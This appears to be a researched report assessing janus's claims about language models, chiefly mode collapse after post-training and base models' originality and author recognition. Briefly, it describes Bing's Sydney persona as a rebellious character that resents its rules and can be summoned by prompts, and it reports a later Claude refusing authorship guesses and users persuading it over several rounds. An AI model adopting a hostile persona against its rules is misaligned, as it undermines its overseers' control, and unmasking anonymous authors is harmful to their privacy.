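# Janus's claims about language models, checked against later evidence

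## Who janus is, and what was claimed

Janus, who posts on X as @repligate, is a pseudonymous writer on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Janus became known for the essay "Simulators" (2022) and for long, open-ended experiments with base models, which are trained only to predict text and have not yet been made into assistants such as ChatGPT. Janus has claimed that training on human feedback makes a model's output collapse onto a few patterns, and that base models have richer abilities than the assistants made from them. Janus has also claimed that personas like Sydney, the hostile and emotional character of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023, would return, and that models absorb what people write about AI. Researchers have since run experiments that bear on all four claims.

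### Public work from 2020 to 2023

Janus began experimenting with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. In an appendix to *Cyborgism* (2023), by Nicholas Kees and janus, janus describes using the model through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that was then the only public way to reach it, and spending hours a day there on simulated histories and invented characters. The results were mostly chaos for the first month or two. But janus noticed that the first continuation was typically far worse than the best of many, and wrote a web app that ran many copies of the game at once and showed up to a dozen continuations side by side. After getting direct access to GPT-3, janus built Loom, an interface that keeps every continuation as a branch of a tree. The user reads several continuations, picks one to continue from, and can return to any earlier fork.

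Janus usually generated a handful of continuations at each fork, sometimes a hundred, and forked again within a paragraph. The largest tree ran to about 10,000 pages, and its longest single branch was about 300. Picking one continuation out of five adds at most 2.3 bits of information from the person choosing, and picking one out of a hundred adds at most 6.6. With three one-in-five choices per page, a 300-page branch would contain at most about 2,000 bits from janus's choices. The appendix describes selection as the main means of steering. Because of this selection, a striking passage from Loom is good evidence that the model can produce such text but poor evidence of how often it does.

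Janus wrote the next two pieces while at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. *Simulators* appeared in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, and offers a vocabulary for thinking about base models. *Mysteries of mode collapse* followed on 8 November and collects cases in which instruction-following models repeatedly gave nearly the same answer. *Cyborgism*, from February 2023, proposes that alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, steer base models by hand with tools like Loom instead of delegating their research to autonomous agents. Kees conceived and wrote much of the piece, janus supplied background ideas and the appendix, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture coined the title word. The main text is therefore weaker evidence of what janus thought than the appendix is.

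### How a base model writes, and what post-training changes

A base model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In training, it receives a stretch of existing text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In *Simulators*, janus uses the sentence "The answer is a question", which yields four exercises: after "The", predict "answer"; after "The answer", predict "is"; and so on.

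A model scores best under this rule, on average, by matching real frequencies. If seven in ten texts that begin the same way continue with the same word, the ideal probability for that word is 0.7. A model that gives it 0.99 gains a little in those seven cases and loses heavily in the other three. So a well-trained base model should spread its probability across several words wherever the text could continue in several ways.

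Writing is then a loop:

1. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, given the text so far.
2. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities.
3. The program adds that token to the end of the text and goes back to the first step.

A setting called temperature, T, makes the token probabilities more or less even. The model gives each token a raw score z, and the program makes the probabilities proportional to exp(z/T). At T = 1 the program draws from the learned distribution, and as T approaches 0 the chance of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches 1. Each drawn token becomes part of the model's next input, so one unlikely draw early on can change all the text that follows.

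This loop doesn't ensure that the model's output is useful. Given a question, a base model may answer it, or may add more questions as if continuing an exam paper. Companies therefore add post-training, which is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant.

One common form is supervised fine-tuning. The loss stays the same, but the text is now a set of chosen example answers, and the model's probabilities move toward the habits of whoever wrote or picked them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, changes the rule itself. People rate or compare answers, and the company trains a second model to predict their ratings. The main model then writes answers of its own, and training raises the probability of the ones that the rating model scores highly. (Companies also use automatic scores, for instance from running a program against tests.)

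RLHF usually adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training aims to maximize the average score r minus β times the drift, where the drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the exact solution to this problem, the probability of an answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β).

If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and 148 times as likely with β = 0.2. If their scores are equal, the starting ratio stays the same. Some narrowing is therefore intended, and the amount depends on β, the ratings and how close a real training run comes to the ideal. The rating model scores one answer at a time, so it cannot reward a model for giving different answers on different occasions,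 even where a person would want that.

### Simulator and simulacrum

Suppose we give a base model the line "I had kept the key for eleven years before anyone asked about it" and run it twice. In the first run, a daughter finds the key in a sugar tin, and the narrator turns out to be an old woman with a family secret. In the second, there is an audit and a new museum director, and the narrator is a curator who once stole something. The opening line leaves open who is speaking, and each sampled token settles a little more about the narrator.

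In janus's terms, the model run in its loop is the simulator. A simulacrum is any character or process that appears in the continuation, so the old woman, the curator, the daughter and the museum are all simulacra. The Conjecture post gives a similar account of the branching, in which sampling a different future from a base model also samples a different past, because the prompt never fixed the past. *Cyborgism* bases its whole proposal on that variety. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) uses literary theory to contrast early models with later, aligned ones. Early models trained on unfiltered text had incoherent personalities, which was a nuisance in conversation but useful for sampling fiction from several perspectives. Alignment work later let developers impose consistent personas.

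Janus distinguishes the simulator from its simulacra because the existing categories of AI didn't fit GPT. Writers on AI safety had mostly sorted imagined AIs into agents that pursue a goal, oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out orders and tools that do one job. Janus argues in *Simulators* that GPT can be made to act like any of these without being one. The essay's main comparison is with physics. A student's failed exam doesn't show that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course material, although those laws governed every movement of the student's pen. By the same reasoning, a bad answer from GPT shows only how one simulacrum performed under one prompt. Janus also proposes the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal, at any level of competence up to the model's own limit.

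Janus defined simulators as models trained by prediction, and contrasted them with the agents that reinforcement learning tends to produce. This definition leaves open whether an assistant still counts as a simulator after post-training, which is where the later disputes begin. Two months after giving the definition, janus wrote in the Conjecture post that one of OpenAI's instruction-following models seemed to behave more like a coherent agent with a goal, and admitted not knowing what to make of it.

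Less of this was new than the essay's reputation suggests, as janus largely acknowledges. *Simulators* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who shortly after GPT-3's release compared the model to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents. It also quotes a short 2019 post by the pseudonymous Gurkenglas on what would follow if text prediction kept improving. Janus later added a note naming *Social Simulacra* as the first published work they had seen that treats GPT in this way.

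In a later comment, kept in *All of janus's Comments + Replies* on the forum LessWrong, janus wrote that the essay "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things", and that it was useful for pointing them out and supplying words for them. Janus thinks that people who find it controversial have mostly misread it. In another comment, janus denied that "simulator theory" predicts anything at odds with the ordinary machine-learning account of the behavior under discussion, though it may help someone reach correct predictions faster. That seems right, but a vocabulary that rules nothing out deserves no credit when things turn out as expected. Any credit janus is due as a forecaster has to come from more definite statements.

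### The four claims

1. *Training on human feedback makes output collapse onto a few patterns.* The earliest wording is in the Conjecture post of 8 November 2022, whose first title was "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". Janus cut the last three words after learning that the main model in the post had probably not gone through RLHF.

2. *Base models hold richer abilities than the assistants made from them.* Half of this is in *Simulators* (September 2022), where janus argues that tests built from questions and correct answers systematically underestimate GPT. The comparison with assistants is explicit by February 2023, when Kees and Janus wrote that fine-tuning and RLHF often collapse a base model's abilities and narrow what a user can get out of it.

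3. *Personas like Sydney would return.* The early wording is a comment by janus from the months after Bing's launch, and it is more an explanation than a forecast. Janus argued that rules forbidding Sydney to discuss emotions or to disagree with users imply a character who needs such rules and "probably despises its chains", and reported that Bing could write prompts to call up this rebellious version.

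4. *Models absorb what people write about AI.* In September 2022 janus gave as the purpose of *Simulators* to put its ideas into words "so GPT can reference them". This is a stated aim, and it takes for granted that later models would learn from the essay.

### What would count as being right

Each of these claims combines an observation, a cause janus proposed for it, and a generalization to other models. Each part gets its own verdict, because one can be right while another is wrong. In the mode collapse case, janus saw a model repeat itself, blamed RLHF, and took the problem to be general. The repetition was real whatever caused it, and the generalization could still be true of RLHF even though the model janus observed had been trained another way.

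Each claim is judged first by its date. A statement made after the result was public is an interpretation, perhaps a good one, and not a prediction. Janus's comment on Sydney came too late to predict the Sydney of February 2023, but early enough to count as a prediction about models trained since. Janus says in the comment that the rebellious Sydney was of a kind "I warned about", which would make the prediction earlier, but a warning counts only from the earliest date it can be shown to have been made.

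The claims also differ in how easily they could be shown false. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can test the claim about collapse onto a few patterns by measuring entropy, the spread of those probabilities over the possible outputs, before and after training. The claim about "richer abilities" must specify the number of attempts before it can be tested, because an assistant may do better on a single attempt while its base model does better given a hundred. The prediction that Sydney would "return" would succeed if a model showed the same hostility uninvited, but not if it played Sydney at a user's request, which only requires having read about Sydney. Nobody doubts that models learn facts about AI from their training text, so the claim that they absorb what people write is worth testing only if it means that such text changes how they behave.

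This report also considers whether janus's claims were new, because a true claim deserves little credit if it was already common knowledge. Janus wrote in a later comment that the mode collapse post's biggest contribution was to popularize a phrase for the phenomenon in language models. The post gathers earlier examples from OpenAI, so janus can't have been the first to notice the phenomenon, though janus may have been the first to use that name for it in language models.

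Many of janus's statements are posts on X or remarks on Discord, with no probability or deadline. Janus introduced a set of notes on GPT-4's base model as scattered qualitative impressions, drawn mostly from Discord messages, and was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share the outputs behind them. In another comment, janus reports having called something "explicitly in many places and many ways" and offers a meme as a favorite instance, after which a reader asked for someone to spell it out. Janus was more precise in some cases, such as a test of whether GPT-4's base model could name the author of a comment, for which janus gave percentages and offered the code. When a claim has no probability, nobody can work out whether janus was overconfident, and when it has no deadline, it can't be counted as wrong just because it hasn't come true yet. Someone who posts a great deal will also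 be right about some things by luck, and those are the posts that people repeat. We therefore can't calculate a hit rate, but we can use the dated texts to check, claim by claim, what janus had committed to before the evidence came in.

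## Does human-feedback training cause mode collapse?

For the Conjecture post of November 2022, janus gave the same prompts to davinci, the base version of GPT-3, and to text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and which janus believed had gone through RLHF. Text-davinci-002's answers varied far less than davinci's. Janus called this mode collapse, borrowing the term for a common fault in an older kind of generative model.

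### What janus observed

davinci continued the question "Are bugs real?" in many different ways. Even at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 replied nearly every time that there is no one answer and it is up to the individual to decide. It often assigned the next token a probability above 99%. A model that assigns 99% to each of thirty tokens in a row will write those same thirty tokens about 74% of the time. At 70% per token, it would write them about twice in 100,000 tries.

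Janus first suspected that text-davinci-002 had overlearned a diplomatic reply to controversial questions, but that would not explain its random numbers. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. With other wordings, text-davinci-002's top number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10% to 70%.

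People are bad at picking random numbers, so a model that imitates a person should be biased too. To rule out this explanation, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. But text-davinci-002 was still heavily biased toward one number, this time the highest.

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p summed over the possible outputs, measures such a bias in bits. If all 101 integers are equally likely, the entropy is 6.7 bits. If one number has a 70% chance and the others share the rest equally, it is 2.9 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options, which falls from 101 to about 7 in this example.

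Janus also edited the model's answer about bugs partway through and let it continue at temperature 0. One edit changed a single word, and another inserted the remark that some people believe in bugs because they mistake shadows for substance. Both times, the continuation reflected the edit for a while and then returned to the old template. In the second case, it ended with exactly the same sentence as before. Janus called such endings attractors and had found none like them in the base model. A different edit broke the pattern, and the model concluded, with equally high probabilities, that bugs are probably real.

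The collapse depended on the prompt. Questions and instructions were very likely to trigger it. But when janus formatted the request as a Python interpreter session, text-davinci-002's random numbers were spread more evenly than davinci's.

### Why a higher temperature did not help

Some people told janus that mode collapse was just a lower effective temperature. If so, a higher temperature setting should undo it. Janus tried 1.4, which changed little, and 1.9, which soon produced nonsense. Until the first nonsense token appeared, the text at 1.9 still closely followed the "no universal answer" template.

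An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose one cliché has a probability of 0.99, ten sensible tokens share 0.005, and 10,000 nonsense tokens share another 0.005. At temperature 2, the program takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the cliché has a value of 0.995. Each sensible token goes from 0.0005 to 0.022, which makes 0.22 for all ten. Each nonsense token goes from 0.0000005 to 0.0007, which makes 7.07 for all 10,000.

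| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.6 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cliché | 99% | 44% | 12% |
| Ten sensible alternatives | 0.5% | 4% | 3% |
| 10,000 nonsense tokens | 0.5% | 52% | 85% |

No temperature raises the sensible alternatives above 4%. Deleting the cliché would give them half of the probability. But janus pointed out that deleting every near-certain token can't work as a general rule, because some tokens, such as the second half of a word, should be near certain. Repairing the distribution therefore requires knowing which tokens should have high probability.

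### The mistake about RLHF

Eleven days after the post, janus announced that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Janus had talked with dozens of people over several months about the model's oddities "due to RLHF", and no one had objected. Janus apologized for helping to spread the error.

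Janus still held the general claim, though. In the corrected Conjecture post, janus notes that OpenAI had used the same human feedback data for text-davinci-002 as for its RLHF models. Text-davinci-002 may also have copied the collapse from another model, because the highly rated outputs it was trained on came mostly from models that OpenAI had already trained further.

Janus's other defense was that RLHF models collapse too, and the examples were models that OpenAI had over-optimized, meaning trained too hard against a scoring model. One was a summarizer that forced almost every post into a single template, which contained misspellings. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, told janus about another, which had been rewarded for positive sentiment and whose stories all ended up at a wedding party. In at least one case it broke off the story and started a new one about a wedding.

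These examples show that reinforcement learning against a learned score can collapse a model's output. They are weak evidence about ordinary assistants because both models were trained far past the point where more training helped. The wedding story is also secondhand, and that model was rewarded for cheerfulness rather than for answers that people rated highly.

The basic idea was not new either. Earlier in 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* had argued that plain reinforcement learning is a flawed way to fine-tune language models because it leads to "distribution collapse". Janus added a vivid demonstration in a model that thousands of people were using, and the observation about attractors.

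### A failed replication

In March 2023 a second post from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, repeated some of the tests on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had in fact trained with RLHF. That model did not show the collapse to 97. The post compared it with text-davinci-002 and their shared base model, code-davinci-002, on four random-number prompts, two of them janus's. The base model did not consistently have the highest entropy, and on one further prompt it had the lowest.

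The post also retested one of Janus's fiction examples. Janus had asked text-davinci-002 for stories about a lawyer hired by LaMDA, a Google chatbot, and the lawyer kept walking out early. With davinci, the lawyer left in six of ten stories, so the prompt may explain the ending more than the training does. But the comparison used a temperature of 0.3, which makes any model's output less varied.

The post argued on theoretical grounds that RLHF's penalty for drifting from the base model limits how far entropy can fall. Ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty, so if anything it should cause more collapse.

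This was good evidence against janus's explanation of the number 97, but weaker evidence against collapse in general. The two new prompts imitated a Python session and a shell command, and janus had already reported that a Python format removes the bias. The author acknowledged that assistants are not usually prompted this way, but reported that early attempts to rephrase the prompts as questions had not produced a collapse either.

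The pseudonymous writer gwern objected in the comments that the post was measuring the wrong thing. Gwern had spent hours asking both models for Japanese waka verse. text-davinci-002 varied its topics and forms easily, while text-davinci-003 produced only greeting-card sentiment. A model can have many choices at each token and still produce similar answers. Christiano's wedding model might well have had normal token entropy, because its stories could include all sorts of incidents before the wedding. Gwern suggested comparing whole answers by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and thought janus might be "right for the wrong reasons". The post's author replied that the aim had not been to call janus's results wrong, and that they had tried embeddings but dropped them because similar answers came out far apart.

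### The phenomenon

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras have since run Gwern's test properly. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), they studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured variety of wording separately from variety of meaning.

The average distance in meaning between two answers to the same prompt fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in the finished Think model, which reasons before it answers, and to 0.11 in the Instruct model, which answers directly. Variety of wording stayed level or rose. In story writing, Think's score for wording went up from 0.23 to 0.80 while its score for meaning went down from 0.54 to 0.20. This is very close to what gwern described. (The samples were drawn at temperature 0.6, where base models tend to repeat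 themselves, and this may account for part of the low starting score for wording.)

Some of the variety that training removes isn't worth keeping. For example, a base model's answers to a math problem vary partly because many of them are wrong. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 57–64% of the loss of variety remained in math and 83% on a test of following instructions, but less than 10% on one coding test. In story writing, an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, although the finished models' stories were more alike.

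Much of the narrowing happens at the start of an answer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the effective number of next tokens, calculated from entropy as in the random-number example. Post-training typically cut this number by a factor of two to five over the whole answer. For the first few tokens, it fell from as high as 12 to 1.2.

Janus's dice test gives a similar result on later models. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to roll a fair die 600 times. It rolled a four 297 times and a six once, and it never rolled a one. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, it named California 95 times out of 100.

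The model may still be able to produce the missing variety. Zhang and colleagues propose asking for several answers at once, each with a probability. Asked this way, Claude 4 Sonnet named California only 5 times in 100 and covered 20 states instead of 2. In one comparison, the method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. The stated probabilities may add little, since a plain request for a list gave most of the same improvement in the dice test. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found the method no better overall than asking for many answers.

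Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made after training can't fix the collapse on their own, but they tried switching off Think's written reasoning, not asking for lists. The collapse, then, is mainly in responses to ordinary requests for one answer.

Janus was right that mode collapse occurs. It appears in models from several companies, years after text-davinci-002, and on measures that janus did not choose. The tendency is strong but not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, give more varied answers than the human-made data they should match.

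### RLHF as a cause

The argument that RLHF's penalty protects diversity depends on β, the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score, so a small β magnifies small differences in score. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) works out what this implies for common settings. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by only 0.1, then with β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a commonly used value, the higher-scoring answer ends up e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely. Training that works exactly as specified can therefore turn a slight preference in the scoring model into a near certainty.

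Under ideal training, an answer that was rare at the start stays rare if all answers score equally. Real training can reduce variety further. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model had favored.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation. A real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution exactly. If the penalty is weak, training then moves toward a distribution that the network can represent and that scores almost perfectly, which tends to be one with nearly all its weight on a few valid answers. Collapse is not inevitable, though. GX-Chen and colleagues changed how the rewards are computed, which takes two lines of code, and many runs then produced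 1 and 2 about equally often.

So far this would apply to any reward. Zhang and colleagues add a reason that is specific to human ratings, which is that people prefer familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings, where both answers in a pair had the same score for correctness, and checked whether the raters found the more predictable one more helpful. They modeled the rating as

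r = true usefulness + α log p,

where p is the probability that a base model gives to the answer. If raters don't care about familiarity, α is zero. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models, each with an error of about 0.07.

Putting this rating into the ideal solution raises the base model's probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β, so among equally useful answers, the more familiar ones become more likely. With γ = 5, an answer that was twice as likely as another equally useful answer becomes 32 times as likely. Requests for jokes and stories have many answers that are about equally good, so familiarity determines which ones the model favors.

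This account doesn't fit janus's original observations very well, though familiarity may explain why assistants keep telling the same joke about coffee. It predicts that the trained model will share the base model's favorite and prefer it more strongly. But the base model, davinci, leaned toward 42, not the trained model's 97, and janus found little relation between the two models' rankings of numbers. The formula also describes something close to lowering the temperature, which raising the temperature should largely reverse, but it did not in janus's trials.

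There is also evidence from GPT-4, which did go through RLHF. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 became less well calibrated on exam-style questions after post-training, meaning that the probabilities it assigned to answers were a worse match for how often those answers were correct. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists this result alongside several earlier papers in which reinforcement learning made a model's samples less varied. Even the March 2023 replication post acknowledges that GPT-4 is an RLHF model with lower entropy.

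RLHF can therefore cause mode collapse, and there is a good explanation of why. Janus was right about this too, although the model that led Janus to make the claim was not evidence for it.

### RLHF as the distinctive cause

The original title blamed RLHF in particular. To test that, we need to compare RLHF with other kinds of post-training, and Olmo 3 comes close to a controlled comparison. Its Think and Instruct versions both went through three stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning. The second was direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one, without a separate rating model. The third was reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. A further group of models, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the base model's variety of meaning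 each stage removed or restored:

| | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7% | 93% |

Imitating example answers did most of the damage, and reinforcement learning did the least. Think's examples came from only two other AI models, while Instruct's came from a broader mix, which is probably why Think lost more at that stage. (Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety, so its figure is not an independent measurement.)

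The table doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse, because no stage of Olmo 3's training used a rating model built from human judgments, and a reward for correct math does not favor one style of story over another. RL-Zero also kept its variety but solved only 50–61% of a set of grade-school math problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Think.

Other comparisons link the loss of variety to different stages of training. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures variety by how predictable each answer becomes to a language model that has read the previous ones. Variety fell at every step, from the base model through fine-tuning and DPO to reinforcement learning, and all three comparisons specified in advance were statistically significant. *TMS* (2026) found that fine-tuning alone sharply reduced the entropy of answers to math problems, because each problem came with a single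 example solution and training on it made other valid solutions less likely. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning moved variety up or down toward that of the training data, but accepts that training on preferences reduces variety.

Janus's first version was wrong to single out RLHF as the cause of mode collapse. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of answers can collapse a model just as thoroughly, and text-davinci-002 was an example. Janus drew part of this conclusion within two weeks, writing in the correction that some other training method evidently produces the same effect. The evidence supports a broader claim than the original title made, that post-training usually narrows what a model writes. The amount of narrowing depends on the example answers, the scores and the strength of the penalty.

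## Do base models hold abilities that assistants lose?

The claim that base models have richer abilities than assistants can mean several things. Base models may write in more styles and imitate more voices. They may infer more from a text about who wrote it and in what setting. Or post-training may mostly select from abilities the base model already has and add few new ones. Less varied writing does not necessarily mean that a model has lost an ability. An assistant may tell the same joke every time and still come up with others when a user asks for a list.

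Janus clearly believed that base models have writing abilities that assistants lose, since *Cyborgism* proposes working with base models because of their variety. Janus also tested whether a base model could infer who wrote a comment, but compared it with another base model rather than an assistant. The idea that post-training mostly selects from what a base model can already do comes from research on reinforcement learning. It fits janus's habit of picking the best of many continuations, but it should not be attributed to janus.

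Janus didn't think assistants had lost every ability. In a discussion of whether language models can make original jokes, janus wrote that every chat model they had encountered could, even ChatGPT-4, which janus considered as lifeless as any.

### Variety and imitation

In the Discord notes on GPT-4's base model, janus finds it much more intelligent than code-davinci-002, the base model of GPT-3.5. Often all four continuations on screen contained correct and insightful technical information. The GPT-4 base model was also harder to steer. Small changes to the prompt mattered more, and once the model had settled on an interpretation of the prompt, janus could not easily change it by adding contrary evidence. One reader replied that a better predictor should behave this way, because it draws firmer conclusions from the same text.

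Both of these are base models, so the notes provide little evidence about what assistants lose. Testing janus's claim requires comparing them with a post-trained model, such as the public GPT-4 that Gwern asked about in a reply.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They tested the base model at two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and four post-trained versions of each. Three came from Tulu, a public training recipe: one with supervised fine-tuning, one with DPO, and one with the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. The fourth was Meta's own assistant, Llama-Instruct.

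When West and Potts asked for one integer from 0 to 10, the post-trained models leaned toward 7, much as text-davinci-002 had leaned toward 97. When asked for ten integers, all three Tulu models at 70 billion parameters spread their numbers more evenly than the base model did, but they did so by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers contain no repeats only about once in 650 tries, yet this was the most common outcome for every post-trained model. The base model's sequences most often had three repeats, which is also the most likely number for random draws.

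The models also played rock paper scissors and a form of hide-and-seek. The opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities and always countered its likeliest move. These are the scores of the larger models, as the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

| | Rock paper scissors | Hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71 |
| Base model | −15 | 51 |
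| Tulu, fine-tuning | −21 | 6 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34 | −30 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −34 | −34 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50 | −38 |

The post-trained models became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, but the base models did not. These games reward little besides unpredictability, so they mostly measure mode collapse again, in a setting where it hurts performance. An assistant that can call a random number generator would not have this problem.

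Poetry is closer to what janus had in mind. West and Potts had the three most relevant 70-billion-parameter models (base, full Tulu and Llama-Instruct) write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones, and paid people to compare them in pairs. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, though each model entered only five poems per topic, so this result rests on four winning poems. One of its coffee poems is about adenosine and synapses, while the assistants wrote about rich aromas in the morning. An assistant wrote the most pleasant poem on every topic and the best-liked poem on three of the four. The base model's typical poem was not well liked, with a median preference rank between tenth and eleventh out of fifteen.

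The base model did better on originality, while the assistants were better liked and scored higher on the standard benchmarks that West and Potts looked up. Someone who reads many drafts and keeps one, as janus does, would want the base model. Most people read only the first draft, so they would probably want an assistant.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) gives some evidence that base models imitate style better than assistants do. It compared model-written texts with human originals along several dimensions of style. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the originals overall in English. Another base model, davinci-002 (not the tuned text-davinci-002), did very well on a dimension where most models failed. The instruction-tuned GPT-3.5 wrote some kinds of text in nearly the same style regardless of the original. Post-training may not fully explain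 these differences, because davinci-002 was also the last model in the study whose training data contained no text from earlier language models.

Imitating one particular person is harder. For *The many masks LLMs wear*, a writer at Understanding AI gave the largest Llama 3.1 base model 143 words of a new article by Timothy B. Lee. The model named Lee as the author but imitated him poorly. Assistants can imitate people too. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic assistant, only a Reddit username and the name of a forum, and asked for two comments in that user's style. They then asked the same model who had written the comments. For users whom it rated as familiar and could identify from real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the user being imitated 45% of the time. This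 shows that an assistant can retain a good deal about individual styles, though not that its imitations would fool a human reader.

Later evidence supports Janus's claim for variety and originality, where West and Potts compared versions of the same model. The claim is also plausible for imitation, but there is less evidence for it.

### Recognizing an author

A model can predict the next word better if it can work out who is writing, because an economist and a teenager will continue the same sentence differently. A base model therefore learns to infer something about a text's author without anyone training it to identify authors. Janus, gwern and others call this ability truesight. The benchmark proposal *Truesight* describes most of the evidence for it as anecdotal.

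Janus made one of the few early measurements, using two comments on the same LessWrong post, one by gwern and one by Beth Barnes, who works on evaluating AI systems. Janus gave GPT-4's base model the text of each comment followed by "comment by" and recorded the probabilities for the next token. The model assigned gwern a probability of about 92% for gwern's comment and Barnes about 6% for hers.

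Six percent is more impressive than it looks, because the model gave Barnes's name about 1,100 times the probability after her own comment that it gave after gwern's. Both comments were about the same post, so the topic can't account for that difference. Davinci-002, a weaker base model whose training data ended on the same date, did far worse on both comments. Janus predicted that GPT-5 would be able to identify Barnes.

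The replies showed that this established little about assistants. One reader pointed out that gwern is an easy case, with more than 11,000 comments on LessWrong. The same reader had tested GPT-3 on new tweets from random accounts with over 10,000 followers, and estimated its accuracy at about 10% after allowing for tweets that gave the author away. Another reader asked the public chat version of GPT-4 janus's question about gwern's comment, and it named gwern in 10 tries out of 10. A model that is right 92% of the time would get all ten right 43% of the time, so the chat model did at least roughly as well. Gwern later found that both GPT-4's base model and the assistant ChatGPT-4o correctly attributed a different comment.

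A more recent informal test favors base models. The pseudonymous blogger dynomight showed an unpublished post to ten chat models, and only Claude 4.5 Opus and Kimi K2 named the right author. Five of the other eight guessed Scott Alexander, who is much better known. A reader then pasted the post into the 2024 base version of Llama 3.1 and added "Author:", a cue that suits a base model well. The model answered "dynomiiiiiiiiiight". The extra letters probably come from an old subscription form on dynomight's site, which may also have made the name easier to predict. Each chat model got only one or two tries, so the result is suggestive at best, though it is odd that a much older model named the author when eight newer ones did not.

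In 2026, assistants became good enough at identifying writers from their prose to alarm people. Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column, and from a school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It failed to identify friends of hers who had published little, although it sometimes named other people from the same circle. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, got the same result, though he describes himself as one of the most minor writers on the internet.

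*Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused more often and guessed wrong every time on prompts close to those that had worked with 4.7. Other users had mixed results. One succeeded with 500 words from a forthcoming post, then failed with another text even after four rounds of persuasion. Several commenters suspected that post-training was the cause, and one suggested putting the same question to the base and post-trained versions of an open model, which would be a much better test than more anecdotes about Claude.

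Desai and colleagues have since measured assistants' ability to identify who wrote a text on a large scale. They gave each model a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference, whose texts and authors had never been public. It also identified the account behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. The figure was 69% for people with more than 500 posts in the forum over the previous year and 2% for people with none.

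Post-training can even help here, because assistants can reason at length before answering. On Reddit accounts that Fable 5.2 rated as only a little familiar, accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest. But the software used to run a model can also hide the ability. When Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, it gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with only 14 through the ordinary programming interface.

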